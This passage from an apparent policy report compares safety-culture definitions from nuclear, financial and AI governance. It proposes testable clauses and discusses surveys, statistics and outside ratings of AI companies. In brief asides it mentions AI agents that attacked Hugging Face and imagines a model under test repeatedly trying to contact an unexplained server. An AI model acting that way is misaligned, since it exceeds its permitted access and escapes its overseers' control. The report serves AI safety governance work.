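The American counterpart is much shorter. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework describes outcomes that organisations should achieve and lists those on culture under GOVERN 4. The general outcome is that teams are committed to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk. The three more specific outcomes are that policies and practices foster "a critical thinking and safety-first mindset", that teams document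 the risks and potential impacts of their systems and communicate about them more broadly, and that the organisation has practices for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information.

"Safety-first" is stronger than anything in Measure 8.3. But GOVERN 4 contains nothing on what should happen when safety conflicts with a launch date, or on protecting a person who points out the conflict. NIST covers executives' responsibility for AI risk elsewhere in the framework. A company could honestly claim to have achieved GOVERN 4 with only a training course and written risk assessments.

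### What companies have written for themselves

AI companies' own safety policies overlap considerably, but mostly on technical precautions. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' policies in the December edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and identified nine common elements. All twelve policies include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven include protection against theft of the model. Nine set thresholds at which a dangerous ability would require new safeguards, nine specify when the company will test its models, and seven include a commitment to test in a way that does not underestimate what a model can do.

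Nine of the companies set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, but only six did both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon, Naver and xAI covered only release, Magic and NVIDIA covered only development, and Cohere covered neither. At least one of these policies has since changed on this point. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version METR had counted, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

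This convergence is real, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. METR itself introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so the companies were partly following the same model. Its comparison also set out to describe what the policies share, so it would not reveal an element that all of them lack. Policies with the same headings can also differ in content. For example, METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields of use, while most others concentrate on catastrophe. The companies have come closer to agreeing on the contents of a safety policy than on the culture that would make people follow it.

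The parts of these policies that do deal with culture vary widely. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025) let staff report breaches anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy. The company also promised to protect them from retaliation and not to use contracts to discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) lets any employee raise concerns about breaches of the framework or about how the company applies it. xAI's 2025 framework mentions whistleblower protections for staff who raise concerns about imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. The 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta cover which senior people review a risky model in more detail than how a junior person might object to it.

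On leadership, the companies mostly describe who decides. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy left the final judgement about a model's abilities to the chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy, who first sought comments from inside and outside the company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the descriptions of how each kind of severe harm might come about. These arrangements mean someone could challenge a decision, but they do not show that anyone will. An advisory group whose members all want to launch may raise few objections.

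The reporting channels in these policies exist mainly so that staff can report that the company has broken its own policy. An engineer may instead be worried about something the policy doesn't mention, such as a model that behaves strangely in a test that wasn't designed to detect it. Companies may have broader reporting rules elsewhere, and OpenAI has a separate policy on raising concerns. A shared definition should cover both kinds of worry, because an organisation learns from the second kind that its policy is incomplete. OpenAI may change its text soon, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

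A 2023 survey suggests that experts were ready to agree on practices before most of these policies existed. Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build very general AI should do. Fifty-one replied, and on average they agreed with every statement. Ninety-eight per cent agreed somewhat or strongly with each of several practices, including risk assessments before release, audits by outsiders and red-teaming. Respondents from AI companies agreed more, on average, than those from universities and civil society.

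That last finding is encouraging, but I would not rely on it heavily. The researchers chose whom to ask, and nearly half of them did not answer. The respondents also agreed on certain things companies should do without having to settle the questions that most of the argument is about three years later: who would pay, who would choose the auditor and what would happen after a bad result.

### Where the lists agree and what AI leaves out

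The table below compares the main lists. "Partly" means that a document covers an element in a weaker or more general form. For the Financial Stability Board, the table includes only its four indicators and its summary of a sound risk culture, because its full guidance is more detailed.

| Element | NRC, 2011 | INPO, 2012 | Reason, 1997 | Financial Stability Board, 2014 | European Union, Measure 8.3 | NIST, GOVERN 4 |
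|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders set an example | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| People answer for their part in safety | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| People can speak up without punishment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| People question assumptions and decisions | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| The organisation fixes the problems it finds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
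| The organisation learns from incidents and near misses | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No, but in other measures | Partly |
| Staff have authority to stop work | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Rewards support safety | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety work has enough resources | No | Yes | No | No | No, but in Measure 8.2 | No |

Speaking up and fixing problems appear in every list except NIST's, and leadership appears in four of the six. Drafters could probably agree on these quickly. They would have more trouble with three other elements, which are weak or missing in the AI texts and are also the most likely to interrupt somebody's work.

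Near misses are the least neglected of the three. Measure 8.3 does not mention them, but other parts of the European code do. Signatories must consider information about near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss involving a similar model can be a reason to reassess their whole framework. However, the code's commitment on serious incidents requires a company to report to the authorities only after a serious incident, when it may include data on related near misses. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had failed at the last step, other companies would have had just as much to learn, but that commitment would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone.

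A questioning attitude appears only in a weaker form. The European code permits people to challenge decisions about systemic risk. The NRC's trait, under which individuals continuously challenge existing conditions, is closer to a duty, and it applies to everyone and to conditions that nobody has made a decision about. If a test score at an AI company were suspiciously good, staff with permission to challenge decisions might wait for a meeting to do so, whereas staff with a questioning attitude would examine the test. NIST's "critical thinking" is closer to a questioning attitude, but it describes a mindset that policies should foster and doesn't specify what anyone should do.

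Authority to stop work is missing from both official AI texts. The halting conditions in company policies are not a substitute, because they govern what the company decides when a model reaches a known threshold. INPO's version is for someone who sees something strange and does not yet know what it is. Most early warnings are probably of this kind. The NRC's nine traits also omit authority to stop work, so drafters who want it should borrow from the reactor operators rather than their regulator.

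Measure 8.3 resembles guidance from finance more closely than guidance from nuclear power. Its opening items on tone from the top, communication and challenge, and incentives match three of the Financial Stability Board's four headings almost word for word. The fourth heading, accountability, roughly corresponds to Measure 8.1 of the code, which covers who is responsible for what. The items on surveys, reporting channels and retaliation are closer to the nuclear trait on raising concerns, though a likelier source is European whistleblower law, which the code explicitly refers to. The resemblance to the Board's headings does not prove that the drafters copied them.

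The financial model treats some risk as desirable, because banks earn money by taking risks and a regulator wants them to take the right amount. At a nuclear plant, no amount of accident is desirable. In Kroll and colleagues' terms, a company that promises a "balanced approach" to systemic risk has promised risk management, not safety. Some companies may want that, and there is a respectable argument for it, since an AI company that accepted no risk at all would release nothing. But they should choose it knowingly, and not because the phrase was already available.

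### An illustrative draft

The following text illustrates how the elements might fit together. No company or regulator has proposed it, and the numbers are placeholders.

*In an AI development organisation, a good safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that leads everyone, from the board to contractors, to put the prevention of listed losses first when it conflicts with speed, revenue or reputation.*

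The "listed losses" are those on the shared list and on each company's own list. The word "first" restores the priority that the NRC softened in its 2011 wording. Seven elements follow, each with one test that an outsider could carry out.

1. Leaders answer for safety decisions. An executive approves each major release and accepts responsibility for its known risks. Test: a record dated before the release names the executive, lists the safety objections still open and gives the reason for overruling each one.
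2. People can raise concerns. Employees and contractors can report a worry, or their own honest mistake, to someone outside their line of management without suffering for it. Test: every report in a sample chosen by the outsider has a written answer within 30 days.
3. Anyone can stop work. A person who sees something unexpected in a training run or a test can halt it, and whoever wants to resume must show that it is safe. Test: in an unannounced yearly drill, a junior employee calls for a halt and the system's log shows that the work stopped.
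4. Somebody looks for mistakes. People outside the project try to show that the argument for a model's safety is wrong. Test: their report is older than the decision to release, and the final argument answers each of their points.
5. The company learns from near misses. Staff record events that could have caused a listed loss, and the company shares the lessons with other signatories. Test: for each recorded event there is a correction, and a date on which someone checked that it worked.
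6. Rewards support safety. Managers do not lose pay or promotion for a justified delay. Test: the written criteria for bonuses contain no payment that depends only on meeting a launch date.
7. Safety work has enough resources. Safety teams receive the staff, time and computing that the company has promised them. Test: the board's papers show the amounts promised beside the amounts delivered.

A company could pass some of these tests for the wrong reasons. Its near-miss file might be tidy because nobody dares to add to it. The people who look for mistakes might have learnt to find only small ones, as the experiments on appointed critics would suggest. These tests can show that an element is absent more reliably than that it is present. They are still useful, since a company with no record of who approved a release cannot claim to have the first element, whatever its values are.

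The draft leaves out respect, trust and good communication, which both nuclear lists include. They matter, but it is hard to think of a single test for trust that a determined company could not fake. Drafters might reasonably disagree and restore these elements without tests, but they should then label them clearly as aims, so that no company can use its respectful atmosphere to excuse having no way to stop a training run.

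### Two versions of one clause

Negotiators will put pressure on the elements that cost the most, and authority to stop work is an obvious target. Here is a version that every company could sign this afternoon:

*Signatories will foster a culture in which staff feel empowered to pause work where appropriate.*

And here is one, based on the rule that Alder and Birch adopted, that some of them would refuse:

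*Any employee or contractor may stop a training run or a test. It stays stopped until a named person outside the product team has stated in writing why it is safe to resume.*

Suppose an engineer watching a test at two in the morning notices that the model keeps trying to contact a server whose address it has no reason to have. She rings her manager and asks him to stop the test. He needs the results by nine, so he tells her to keep an eye on it. Under the looser clause, the company has probably done nothing wrong. The manager can argue that a pause was not appropriate, and that his colleague plainly felt empowered, since she rang him at that hour. Under the firmer clause, he has broken the agreement, and the log is enough to prove it, even if the server turns out to be harmless.

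The looser clause attracts signatures because each company can interpret it as describing what it already does. Every company would give the answer that INSAG predicted in 1991, and that answer would be accurate, so outsiders learn nothing from a signature.

In the European code, "appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and the EU's AI Office can examine whether a company's measures meet that standard. Rival companies without a common regulator would each decide for themselves what was appropriate, usually after the fact and with their lawyers involved.

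Companies have fair objections to the firmer clause. A false alarm during a large training run would be expensive, a new contractor might misread a normal result, and a disgruntled employee could halt work out of spite. Negotiators often respond to such objections by adding "where practicable" or "reasonable efforts", but those few words undo the clause because outsiders can no longer tell when a company has broken it. Specific concessions are better. The drafters could limit the clause to models above a certain capability, require a second person to confirm the halt of a training run within an hour, or allow discipline for halts made in bad faith. Each of these would narrow the clause but still let outsiders identify a breach.

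Drafters can check any clause by asking each company to describe something it might plausibly do that would breach the clause. If no company can think of anything, the clause has no content and the drafters should rewrite or drop it. The answers will also show where the companies disagree, because a company that can't accept the firmer clause will have to point to the part it objects to.

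## Measuring safety culture inside a company

A company that signs a definition of safety culture will eventually have to let someone assess whether it meets that definition. The kind of records that the illustrative draft asks for are not enough on their own. An assessor has to combine several methods, because each is incomplete and can make the company look better than it is.

Regulators may one day want the results of such measurements. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers should have to show that they keep certain risks below set limits, and it includes safety culture in the evidence a developer could offer. One of its illustrative limits is 1 in 100,000, for biological weapons developed with the help of AI. No interview or survey score can be converted into a probability that small. At best, a regulator could use an assessment of culture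 to judge how far to trust the people who produced the rest of the evidence.

### The assessor's methods

Assessors start with documents because they can read them before meeting anyone. In an AI company, these would include the safety framework, launch approvals, training materials and reviews of past incidents. The assessor reads them to learn how the company reasons, not to check that the file is complete. The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) illustrates this with a fictional nuclear site, Plant X, whose event reports repeatedly mention fire doors left open. Each time, the plant responded with more coaching and a revised procedure. An assessor who read only one report would see a problem and a remedy, but reading them all would show that the remedy did not work and that managers kept choosing it. They may have believed that a new document changes behaviour, or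 they may have stopped worrying about the doors. The guide advises the assessor to record the repetition and leave the explanation open until other methods can test it.

An anonymous survey can reach everyone in the company, and the European code lists such surveys as an example of an indicator. The IAEA recommends sending the questionnaire to the whole workforce, including contractors, or, if that isn't possible, to a random sample of at least 20 per cent. It also warns that a response rate below 70 per cent can undermine the results. Suppose 48 of a company's 100 employees answer, and rate their freedom to raise concerns at an average of 4.2 out of 5. If the other 52 would have given an average of 3.2, the average for all 100 is about 3.7. People who distrust the company may also distrust its survey and not answer it, so the survey often misses the people the assessor most needs to hear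 from.

Interviews help to explain the survey results. In a semi-structured interview, the assessor asks general questions on chosen topics, such as how the company decides to release a model. In an unstructured interview, the assessor lets the interviewee choose the topics and notes which ones they avoid. Questions about particular events work better than questions about feelings. Staff asked "Do people here feel able to delay a release?" may say yes out of politeness, but the assessor can check their answer to "Who last delayed a release, and what happened to them?" The main weakness of interviews is that they are not anonymous, and staff may see the assessor as management's representative.

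Focus groups let the assessor watch how colleagues interact. If the junior engineers wait for the head of department to speak and then agree with him, she learns that they defer to him, which none of them would have told her. The same deference makes focus groups a poor way to collect honest opinions on a sensitive subject.

An assessor can get closer to real decisions by observing people at work. The IAEA gives the example of a manager who dismisses a safety concern in a meeting. It suggests asking whether this was a single incident or a habit, whether the others in the room accepted it, and whether it changed what anybody did. In an AI company, the obvious choice is to attend the release approval meeting. However, people behave differently when someone is watching, and software companies make many decisions in chat messages that a visitor never sees. The assessor would therefore also need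 to read a sample of those messages, and to choose the sample herself.

Finally, she compares what people told her with records of what they did. Near-miss reports are hard to interpret, because a rise can mean that more is going wrong or that staff are more willing to report. The time a company takes to act on them is easier to interpret, if she counts the reports still open. Suppose a company receives 12 reports in a year, closes eight in ten days each and leaves four untouched for 300 days. It can truthfully claim to close reports in ten days on average. The share of all reports closed within 30 days, here two thirds, is a fairer measure.

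Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) explain in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* that NRC inspectors can label each fault they find at a nuclear plant with the habit that contributed most to it. At the time, the NRC treated four or more faults with the same label within 12 months as a theme, and then considered whether the plant was doing enough about it. Someone assessing an AI company could do the same with its incident reviews. Four reviews in a year that mention a rushed deadline would be harder to put down to bad luck than one.

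When the NRC itself assesses a plant's safety culture, its inspectors use interviews, structured observation, document review and case studies. In an AI company, a case study could follow a single release from the first worrying test to the final approval, using the other three methods on the same events. That takes time, but it is probably the best protection against the company showing assessors only its best work.

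### One nuclear assessment from start to finish

In the IAEA's method, a company assesses itself, usually with outside help the first time. Senior managers agree on the scope and appoint a senior manager to champion the assessment. They then choose a team, typically 8 to 12 people, that represents every level and function and includes at least one safety culture specialist. The team trains, plans the work and explains it to staff before collecting information.

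The team then uses five methods: document review, questionnaires, observation, focus groups and interviews. They analyse the results of each method separately before combining them. This is slower than pooling the results from the start, but it reduces the risk that an assessor who has seen a bad survey score will interpret every interview as confirming it.

In the analysis, the team first describes the culture without judging it, then compares that description with the IAEA's framework of five characteristics, such as clear leadership for safety. The questionnaire at Plant X shows why the IAEA insists on this order. Managers there agreed more strongly than maintenance staff that people commonly shared operational knowledge, and mechanics under 25 agreed less than their older colleagues. The fictional assessor records the age difference but leaves out her first explanation, that older staff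 are hoarding knowledge to protect their jobs, because the young mechanics may simply not know whom to ask.

The assessment team reports its findings to management first and then to the whole workforce, preferably in meetings where people can dispute them. Managers work out remedies with the affected staff, and somebody checks progress 6 to 18 months after the assessment. Companies typically repeat a full assessment every two or three years. An AI company can release several generations of models in that time, so it would need to check some of its records much more often.

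The IAEA also sends outside teams to assess safety culture at nuclear sites, but only when the operator requests a visit. According to the IAEA's *ISCA review mission*, a team with at least two safety culture experts spends two to three weeks at the site, uses the same five methods and usually returns 18 to 24 months later.

The IAEA's guide warns managers against treating the results as a report card, because each organisation's culture is unique and "cannot be compared directly to another culture". The second stage still compares every plant with the same framework, so the warning applies to ranking organisations, not to using a shared definition. AI companies could likewise each measure themselves against one agreed definition without combining the results into a ranking.

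### Building a questionnaire

A company can use a ready-made questionnaire instead of writing its own. One of the best-known is NOSACQ-50, which Pete Kines and other Nordic researchers published in 2011. Respondents rate 50 statements on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements cover seven subjects. Three concern managers: how they put safety first, whether they involve workers in it, and whether they treat people fairly after an accident. The other four concern the work group: its commitment to safety, its refusal to accept risks, its communication and learning, and its trust in safety systems. Some statements are unfavourable, such as one that managers look the other way when someone is careless, so a respondent who agrees with every statement gives contradictory answers.

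The questionnaire measures safety climate in relation to injuries at work. A programmer could easily agree that her group never takes risks if she is thinking about trailing cables. An AI company could use the parts on fair treatment and communication with small changes, but it would need to add statements about harm to people outside the company. It would then have to show that the revised questionnaire still worked.

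The survey that Morrow and colleagues analysed began as 110 statements drawn from INPO, the IAEA, the NRC's inspection programme, earlier research and industry experts. Its developers invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each American nuclear site, and 2,876 gave usable answers. The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds statements that people tend to answer alike. In one half of the sample, the statements fell into nine groups, including management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and questioning attitude. The researchers dropped statements that were repetitive, unclear or unrelated to the rest, which left 60. They then checked that the nine groups still held in the other half.

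One of the nine, "personal responsibility", was nearly useless. It consisted of statements about the respondents themselves, such as that raising concerns was their job. The average answer was 6.5 out of 7, and answers were unrelated to most measures of plant performance. People rate themselves more favourably than they rate their employers, so an AI company should ask engineers what happens around them rather than whether they personally care about safety.

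A questionnaire should also distinguish between groups that are known to differ. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, a conference paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, reports that a dedicated safety culture scale failed to do this at one nuclear plant. If a scale can't distinguish between groups inside a plant, there is little reason to trust it to compare companies.

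Developing and testing a questionnaire takes many people. In *Measuring AI Leadership*, Akben and Coyne (2026) developed one on how leaders handle AI at work. They used 199 records to check whether the statements matched their definitions, 590 to select the best statements, and a further 601 leaders to test the result. They did not study safety culture at AI developers, and one of the two works for a private company, Signalead, but their samples give a rough idea of how many people are needed. Few AI companies could find so many suitable respondents among their own staff, so they would do better to develop one questionnaire together, much as British banks did with their joint survey.

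### What the numbers mean

Safety culture is supposed to be shared, so an assessor first has to find out whether a team agrees. Suppose ten people answer a question on a five-point scale, and three choose 5, four choose 4 and three choose 3. The average is 4. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from that figure, which here is 0.6. If people answered at random, choosing each of the five options equally often, the variance would be 2.0. The agreement index, written r_wg, compares the two:

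r_wg = 1 − 0.6/2.0 = 0.70

A score of 1 means everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means the answers were as scattered as random ones. Researchers often treat 0.70 as the threshold for a shared view. But the index depends heavily on how random answers are assumed to be distributed. Employees seldom give their employer a 1 or a 2. If politeness limits them to 3, 4 and 5, random answers have a variance of only 0.67, and the same ten people score 1 − 0.6/0.67, or about 0.10. Their agreement may reflect politeness rather than a shared view of safety. A team can also agree perfectly that its safety is terrible, so the index has to be read alongside the average.

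The next question is whether teams differ from one another. If they do not, there is little point in comparing them. Take a survey of several teams with ten people each. The within-team mean square describes how much people differ from their own teammates, and here it is 1. The between-team mean square describes how much the team averages differ, multiplied by the size of a team, and here it is 4. If the teams were really all alike, the two figures would be about equal. Two statistics, called intraclass correlations, put the difference to use:

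ICC(1) = (4 − 1) / (4 + 9 × 1) = 3/13 = 0.23

ICC(2) = (4 − 1) / 4 = 3/4 = 0.75

In the first formula, 9 is the number of people in a team minus one. The result means that about 23 per cent of the variation in people's answers is associated with their team. The second figure, ICC(2), shows how reliable the team averages are, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. It falls quickly as teams shrink. If these teams had three members each, all else equal, it would be only 0.47. Many safety teams are that small, so an assessor should not draw strong conclusions from their averages.

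In the nuclear survey, the plants' average scores were reliable, with an ICC(2) above 0.70 for safety culture overall. But the figures that Morrow and colleagues published imply an ICC(1) of roughly 0.06, which means that only about 6 per cent of the variation in individual answers was between plants. The rest was between people at the same plant.

Averages can hide such disagreement when it matters most. Imagine a company of 100 people in which 88 rate their freedom to raise concerns at an average of 4.2 out of 5, while the 12 who test models for safety rate it at 2.5. The company's average is (88 × 4.2 + 12 × 2.5) / 100, or 4.0, which looks good to the board. Yet the 12 testers have the most concerns to raise and report the least freedom to raise them. Even if their score had matched everyone else's, the company's average would have been only 0.2 higher. Safety staff may just be harder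 to please, but an assessor who has only the average won't know there is anything to investigate.

### When a question means two things

Comparing companies raises another problem. Alder and Birch, the two imaginary companies that signed the same rule on halting training runs, now ask staff whether they agree that "people here can raise safety concerns". Alder averages 4.0 and Birch 4.4, so Birch seems to be ahead.

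At Birch, though, most people think of reporting an offensive chatbot reply, which takes one click, while at Alder they think of asking for a halt to a training run. People find it easier to agree with the statement when they have the chatbot report in mind. Researchers describe this with an equation in which an answer equals a starting point plus a slope multiplied by the thing they want to measure. Suppose that staff at both companies have the same freedom to object, scored as 3, and that the slope is 1 at both. If Alder's starting point is 1.0 and Birch's is 1.4, the answers are 4.0 and 4.4, and the whole gap comes from how people read the statement.

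A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it works the same way in different groups. Researchers test this in three steps. They check whether the same statements cluster together in each company, then whether answers change equally with the underlying perception of safety culture (equal slopes), and then whether people with the same perception give the same answers on average (equal starting points). Companies can validly compare their average scores only if the questionnaire passes all three. If it passes only the first two, they can still compare relationships, such as whether freedom to object goes with faster reporting in both. The test needs a few hundred respondents in each company to be dependable, which rules out small laboratories.

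A shared definition makes success more likely, because the questionnaire can state what counts as a safety concern. The test also checks the definition. If Alder and Birch sign the same text but their staff interpret its central terms differently, the agreement extends only to the people who negotiated it. The test can reveal this before an accident happens.

The same problem can arise in one company over time. After a serious incident, staff may start to judge their employer by a stricter standard, and the score may fall even if habits have improved. A company that asks only about impressions cannot tell this from a real decline, so it should also ask about events, such as whether the respondent has seen anyone stop a test in the past six months.

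### Whether scores predict accidents

Morrow and colleagues compared the average survey scores of 63 American nuclear sites, 97 per cent of those operating, with 11 measures of performance. The measures covered 2010, the year of the survey, and 2011. The table shows how each measure correlated with the overall survey score. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that plants with better scores had fewer problems. Asterisks mark results the researchers counted as statistically significant.

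| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Concerns that people at the site took to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings linked to safety culture | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Those that concerned human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Those that concerned finding and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring themes that worried the NRC | −0.23 | −0.26* |
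| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Injuries to staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Nearly all the correlations are in the expected direction, which is better evidence than any one of them alone. The statistically significant ones are modest. Survey scores and unplanned shutdowns had a correlation of −0.37, which means they shared about 14 per cent of their variation (the square of the correlation). With only 63 sites, this estimate is imprecise, and the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.13 and −0.57.

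The 2010 results can't show whether the culture or the problems came first, because staff answered the survey between June and August, when many of that year's problems had already happened. The 2011 results are better in this respect, but a plant with trouble in one year often has trouble in the next for reasons unrelated to its culture. Fewer than half of the invited staff responded, well below the 70 per cent that the IAEA wants. Two authors worked for the regulator and the third for INPO, which owned the survey data, but they openly acknowledged that their study could not establish cause.

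The weak results for injuries may be the most useful finding for AI companies. Researchers usually validate such surveys against injuries, but injuries seem to have little to do with whether a reactor is safe. BP found the same problem at its Texas City refinery. An AI company's equivalent would be complaints about chatbot answers, which are easy to count but may be a poor guide to whether the company could contain a dangerous model.

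Evidence from other industries comes mostly from surveys of safety climate, which researchers have pooled in meta-analyses. As Morrow and colleagues report, Christian and colleagues (2009) found an average correlation of −0.39 between an organisation's safety climate and its accidents and injuries across six studies. Beus and colleagues (2010) found a correlation of −0.24 with injury rates across 11 studies. Both meta-analyses corrected for random measurement error. This correction makes correlations stronger, so the uncorrected nuclear results compare reasonably well with theirs.

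Beus and colleagues also found that injuries predicted an organisation's later climate scores better than the scores predicted later injuries. When someone gets hurt, colleagues conclude that their employer neglects safety. If OpenAI had surveyed its staff in August 2026, the answers would have reflected the attack on Hugging Face as much as the habits that led to it. But the influence runs both ways. Clarke (2006) found a stronger relationship between climate and accidents in six studies that measured climate before counting accidents (0.35) than in 25 that asked about past accidents (0.22).

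AI companies could not repeat the nuclear study because there are too few of them. A correlation of about 0.25 is significant by the usual standard across 63 sites, but across six companies it would have to exceed 0.81, which no study of this kind has come near. Dov Zohar's 2000 study is a better model. It compared work groups within one manufacturing company and found that their safety climate scores predicted minor injuries over the following five months. A large AI company could compare its own teams in this way, using frequent small failures such as tests run without the required isolation. It would learn whether the survey predicts those failures, but not whether a team with few of them will avoid a catastrophe.

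### The survey before Snorre Alpha

On 28 November 2004, gas escaped from a well and rose through the seabed beneath Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Most people on board left by helicopter. Those who stayed pumped heavy drilling mud into the well until the flow stopped. The gas did not ignite, and nobody died. Investigators from Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority found that staff had not followed the company's governing documents, had assessed the risks of the work poorly and had breached the requirements for barriers in the well. They also found that managers had not been involved enough.

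The platform's staff had taken part in a safety culture survey before the blowout. Stian Antonsen compared its results with the later investigations in *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?* (2009) and found two almost opposite descriptions of the same workplace. The survey was favourable and gave no warning of the problems the investigators later described.

This is a serious failure, and it supports the view that questionnaires pick up the values people profess but miss the assumptions they act on. A crew can sincerely believe it follows procedures if everyone has forgotten which ones it skips. But the investigators were biased too, because they knew a blowout had happened and were looking for its causes. A similar inquiry on a platform that had no accident might also have found many breaches.

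One platform also cannot show how often surveys fail, but the nuclear results suggest that they fail fairly often. With a correlation of −0.37, and assuming that both measures follow a bell curve, about 38 of every 100 plants in the better half for survey scores would still be in the worse half for shutdowns. A good score may therefore justify slightly more confidence, but it never justifies cancelling an inspection.

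### How measurement goes wrong

Staff will not answer honestly if they think that managers can identify them, which may be possible even if a survey does not ask for names. If it asks a team of 12 for their seniority (three levels) and length of service (four bands), there are 12 combinations, with an average of one person in each. In the fictional Plant X example, the assessor believes she can guess which manager gave the lowest rating. Guessing would be easier at an AI company, where a specialist team may have only one person who has been there for five years.

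The usual way to protect respondents is to withhold results for groups below a minimum size, often about ten. In the company of 100, the 12 safety staff would just qualify. If three of them did not reply, the company would have to merge the other nine with a larger group, which would hide the lowest score in the company. An outside body that holds the answers could instead combine two years of results, or pool safety staff from several companies. An assessor can also interview the whole team, so that the choice of interviewees does not reveal who said what.

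Employees who fear reprisals may still say so in their employer's surveys. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) reports that many surveys of the NRC's own staff found that an unacceptably high percentage were afraid of reprisals. "Unacceptably" is the judgement of the group, which campaigns on nuclear safety.

A survey of current staff misses critics who have already left. Leike and Robinson, for example, made their complaints about OpenAI when they left. If the unhappiest employees resign each year, the survey score can rise even if nobody changes how they work. Assessors should therefore interview people who left recently, and the company should release those people in writing from any promise not to criticise it.

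Managers can also coach the people who remain. Reminding staff to complete the survey is good practice, but telling them that a poor score would delay the next release is not, and one message can do both. Coaching is easier to spot in interviews, where several people may use the same unusual phrase. The assessor can make coaching less effective by choosing the interviewees herself and asking for examples. She should be most suspicious when opinions and records disagree. The IAEA gives the example of a plant where staff rate their compliance with procedures at 6.7 out of 7, while the plant's own investigations keep finding that people did not follow them.

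The damage is greater when the score becomes a target. If executives earn a bonus for an average of 4.0, the company with 12 worried safety staff has already met the target. It can stay there most easily by ignoring those 12 and improving the mood of the other 88, perhaps with better food. Similarly, staff can meet a target for the number of near-miss reports by reporting trivial events. Companies would do better to set targets for their response, such as explaining to staff within two months what the survey found and what will change.

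### What AI companies have published

As of October 2026, no AI company appears to have published the results of a validated safety culture survey of its staff. The system cards that companies issue with new models mostly describe tests of the model. Companies may well run such surveys privately, as many large employers survey staff every year about their work. Without the results, outsiders who rate AI companies have to judge culture from policies, leaks and resignations.

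A company's first published survey could be simple, with 20 or 30 questions about what people have seen happen and an outside body to collect the answers. The company should publish the wording, the response rate and separate results for safety staff, along with the share of internal safety reports it closed within 30 days. The first year's figures would mean little by themselves, but by the third year readers could see whether the answers and the records were moving in the same direction, and ask the company about it if they were not.

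## Judging AI companies from outside

Outsiders can't survey a company's staff, so they judge its safety culture from ratings, counts of safety staff, testimony from former employees, and reports on incidents. Companies control some of this evidence but have little influence over the rest, which affects how much each kind should be trusted.

### Ratings of published policy

The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition came out in July. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents, news reports and a survey of 35 questions, which five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew. The experts used the same grading scales,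 but each chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

The table gives the overall results and the two domains closest to safety culture. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth none.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | B− |
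| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C− | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Small differences in score mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score was only 0.02 points below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth. Raising a grade by one step usually adds about 0.3 points, so if all seven reviewers had graded OpenAI in all six domains, raising about three of the 42 grades by one step would have kept the C+. A few changes like these could not explain the much wider gap between OpenAI and Mistral.

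SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, rates only the safety frameworks that companies publish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied its method to 12 companies, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that work, which is the part closest to culture. The Future of Life Institute uses the same four headings for its domain on safety frameworks, where risk governance includes clear ownership of risks, independent oversight and a "safety-oriented culture". The Institute also drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers chose the grades, so when the two ratings agree about a company, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

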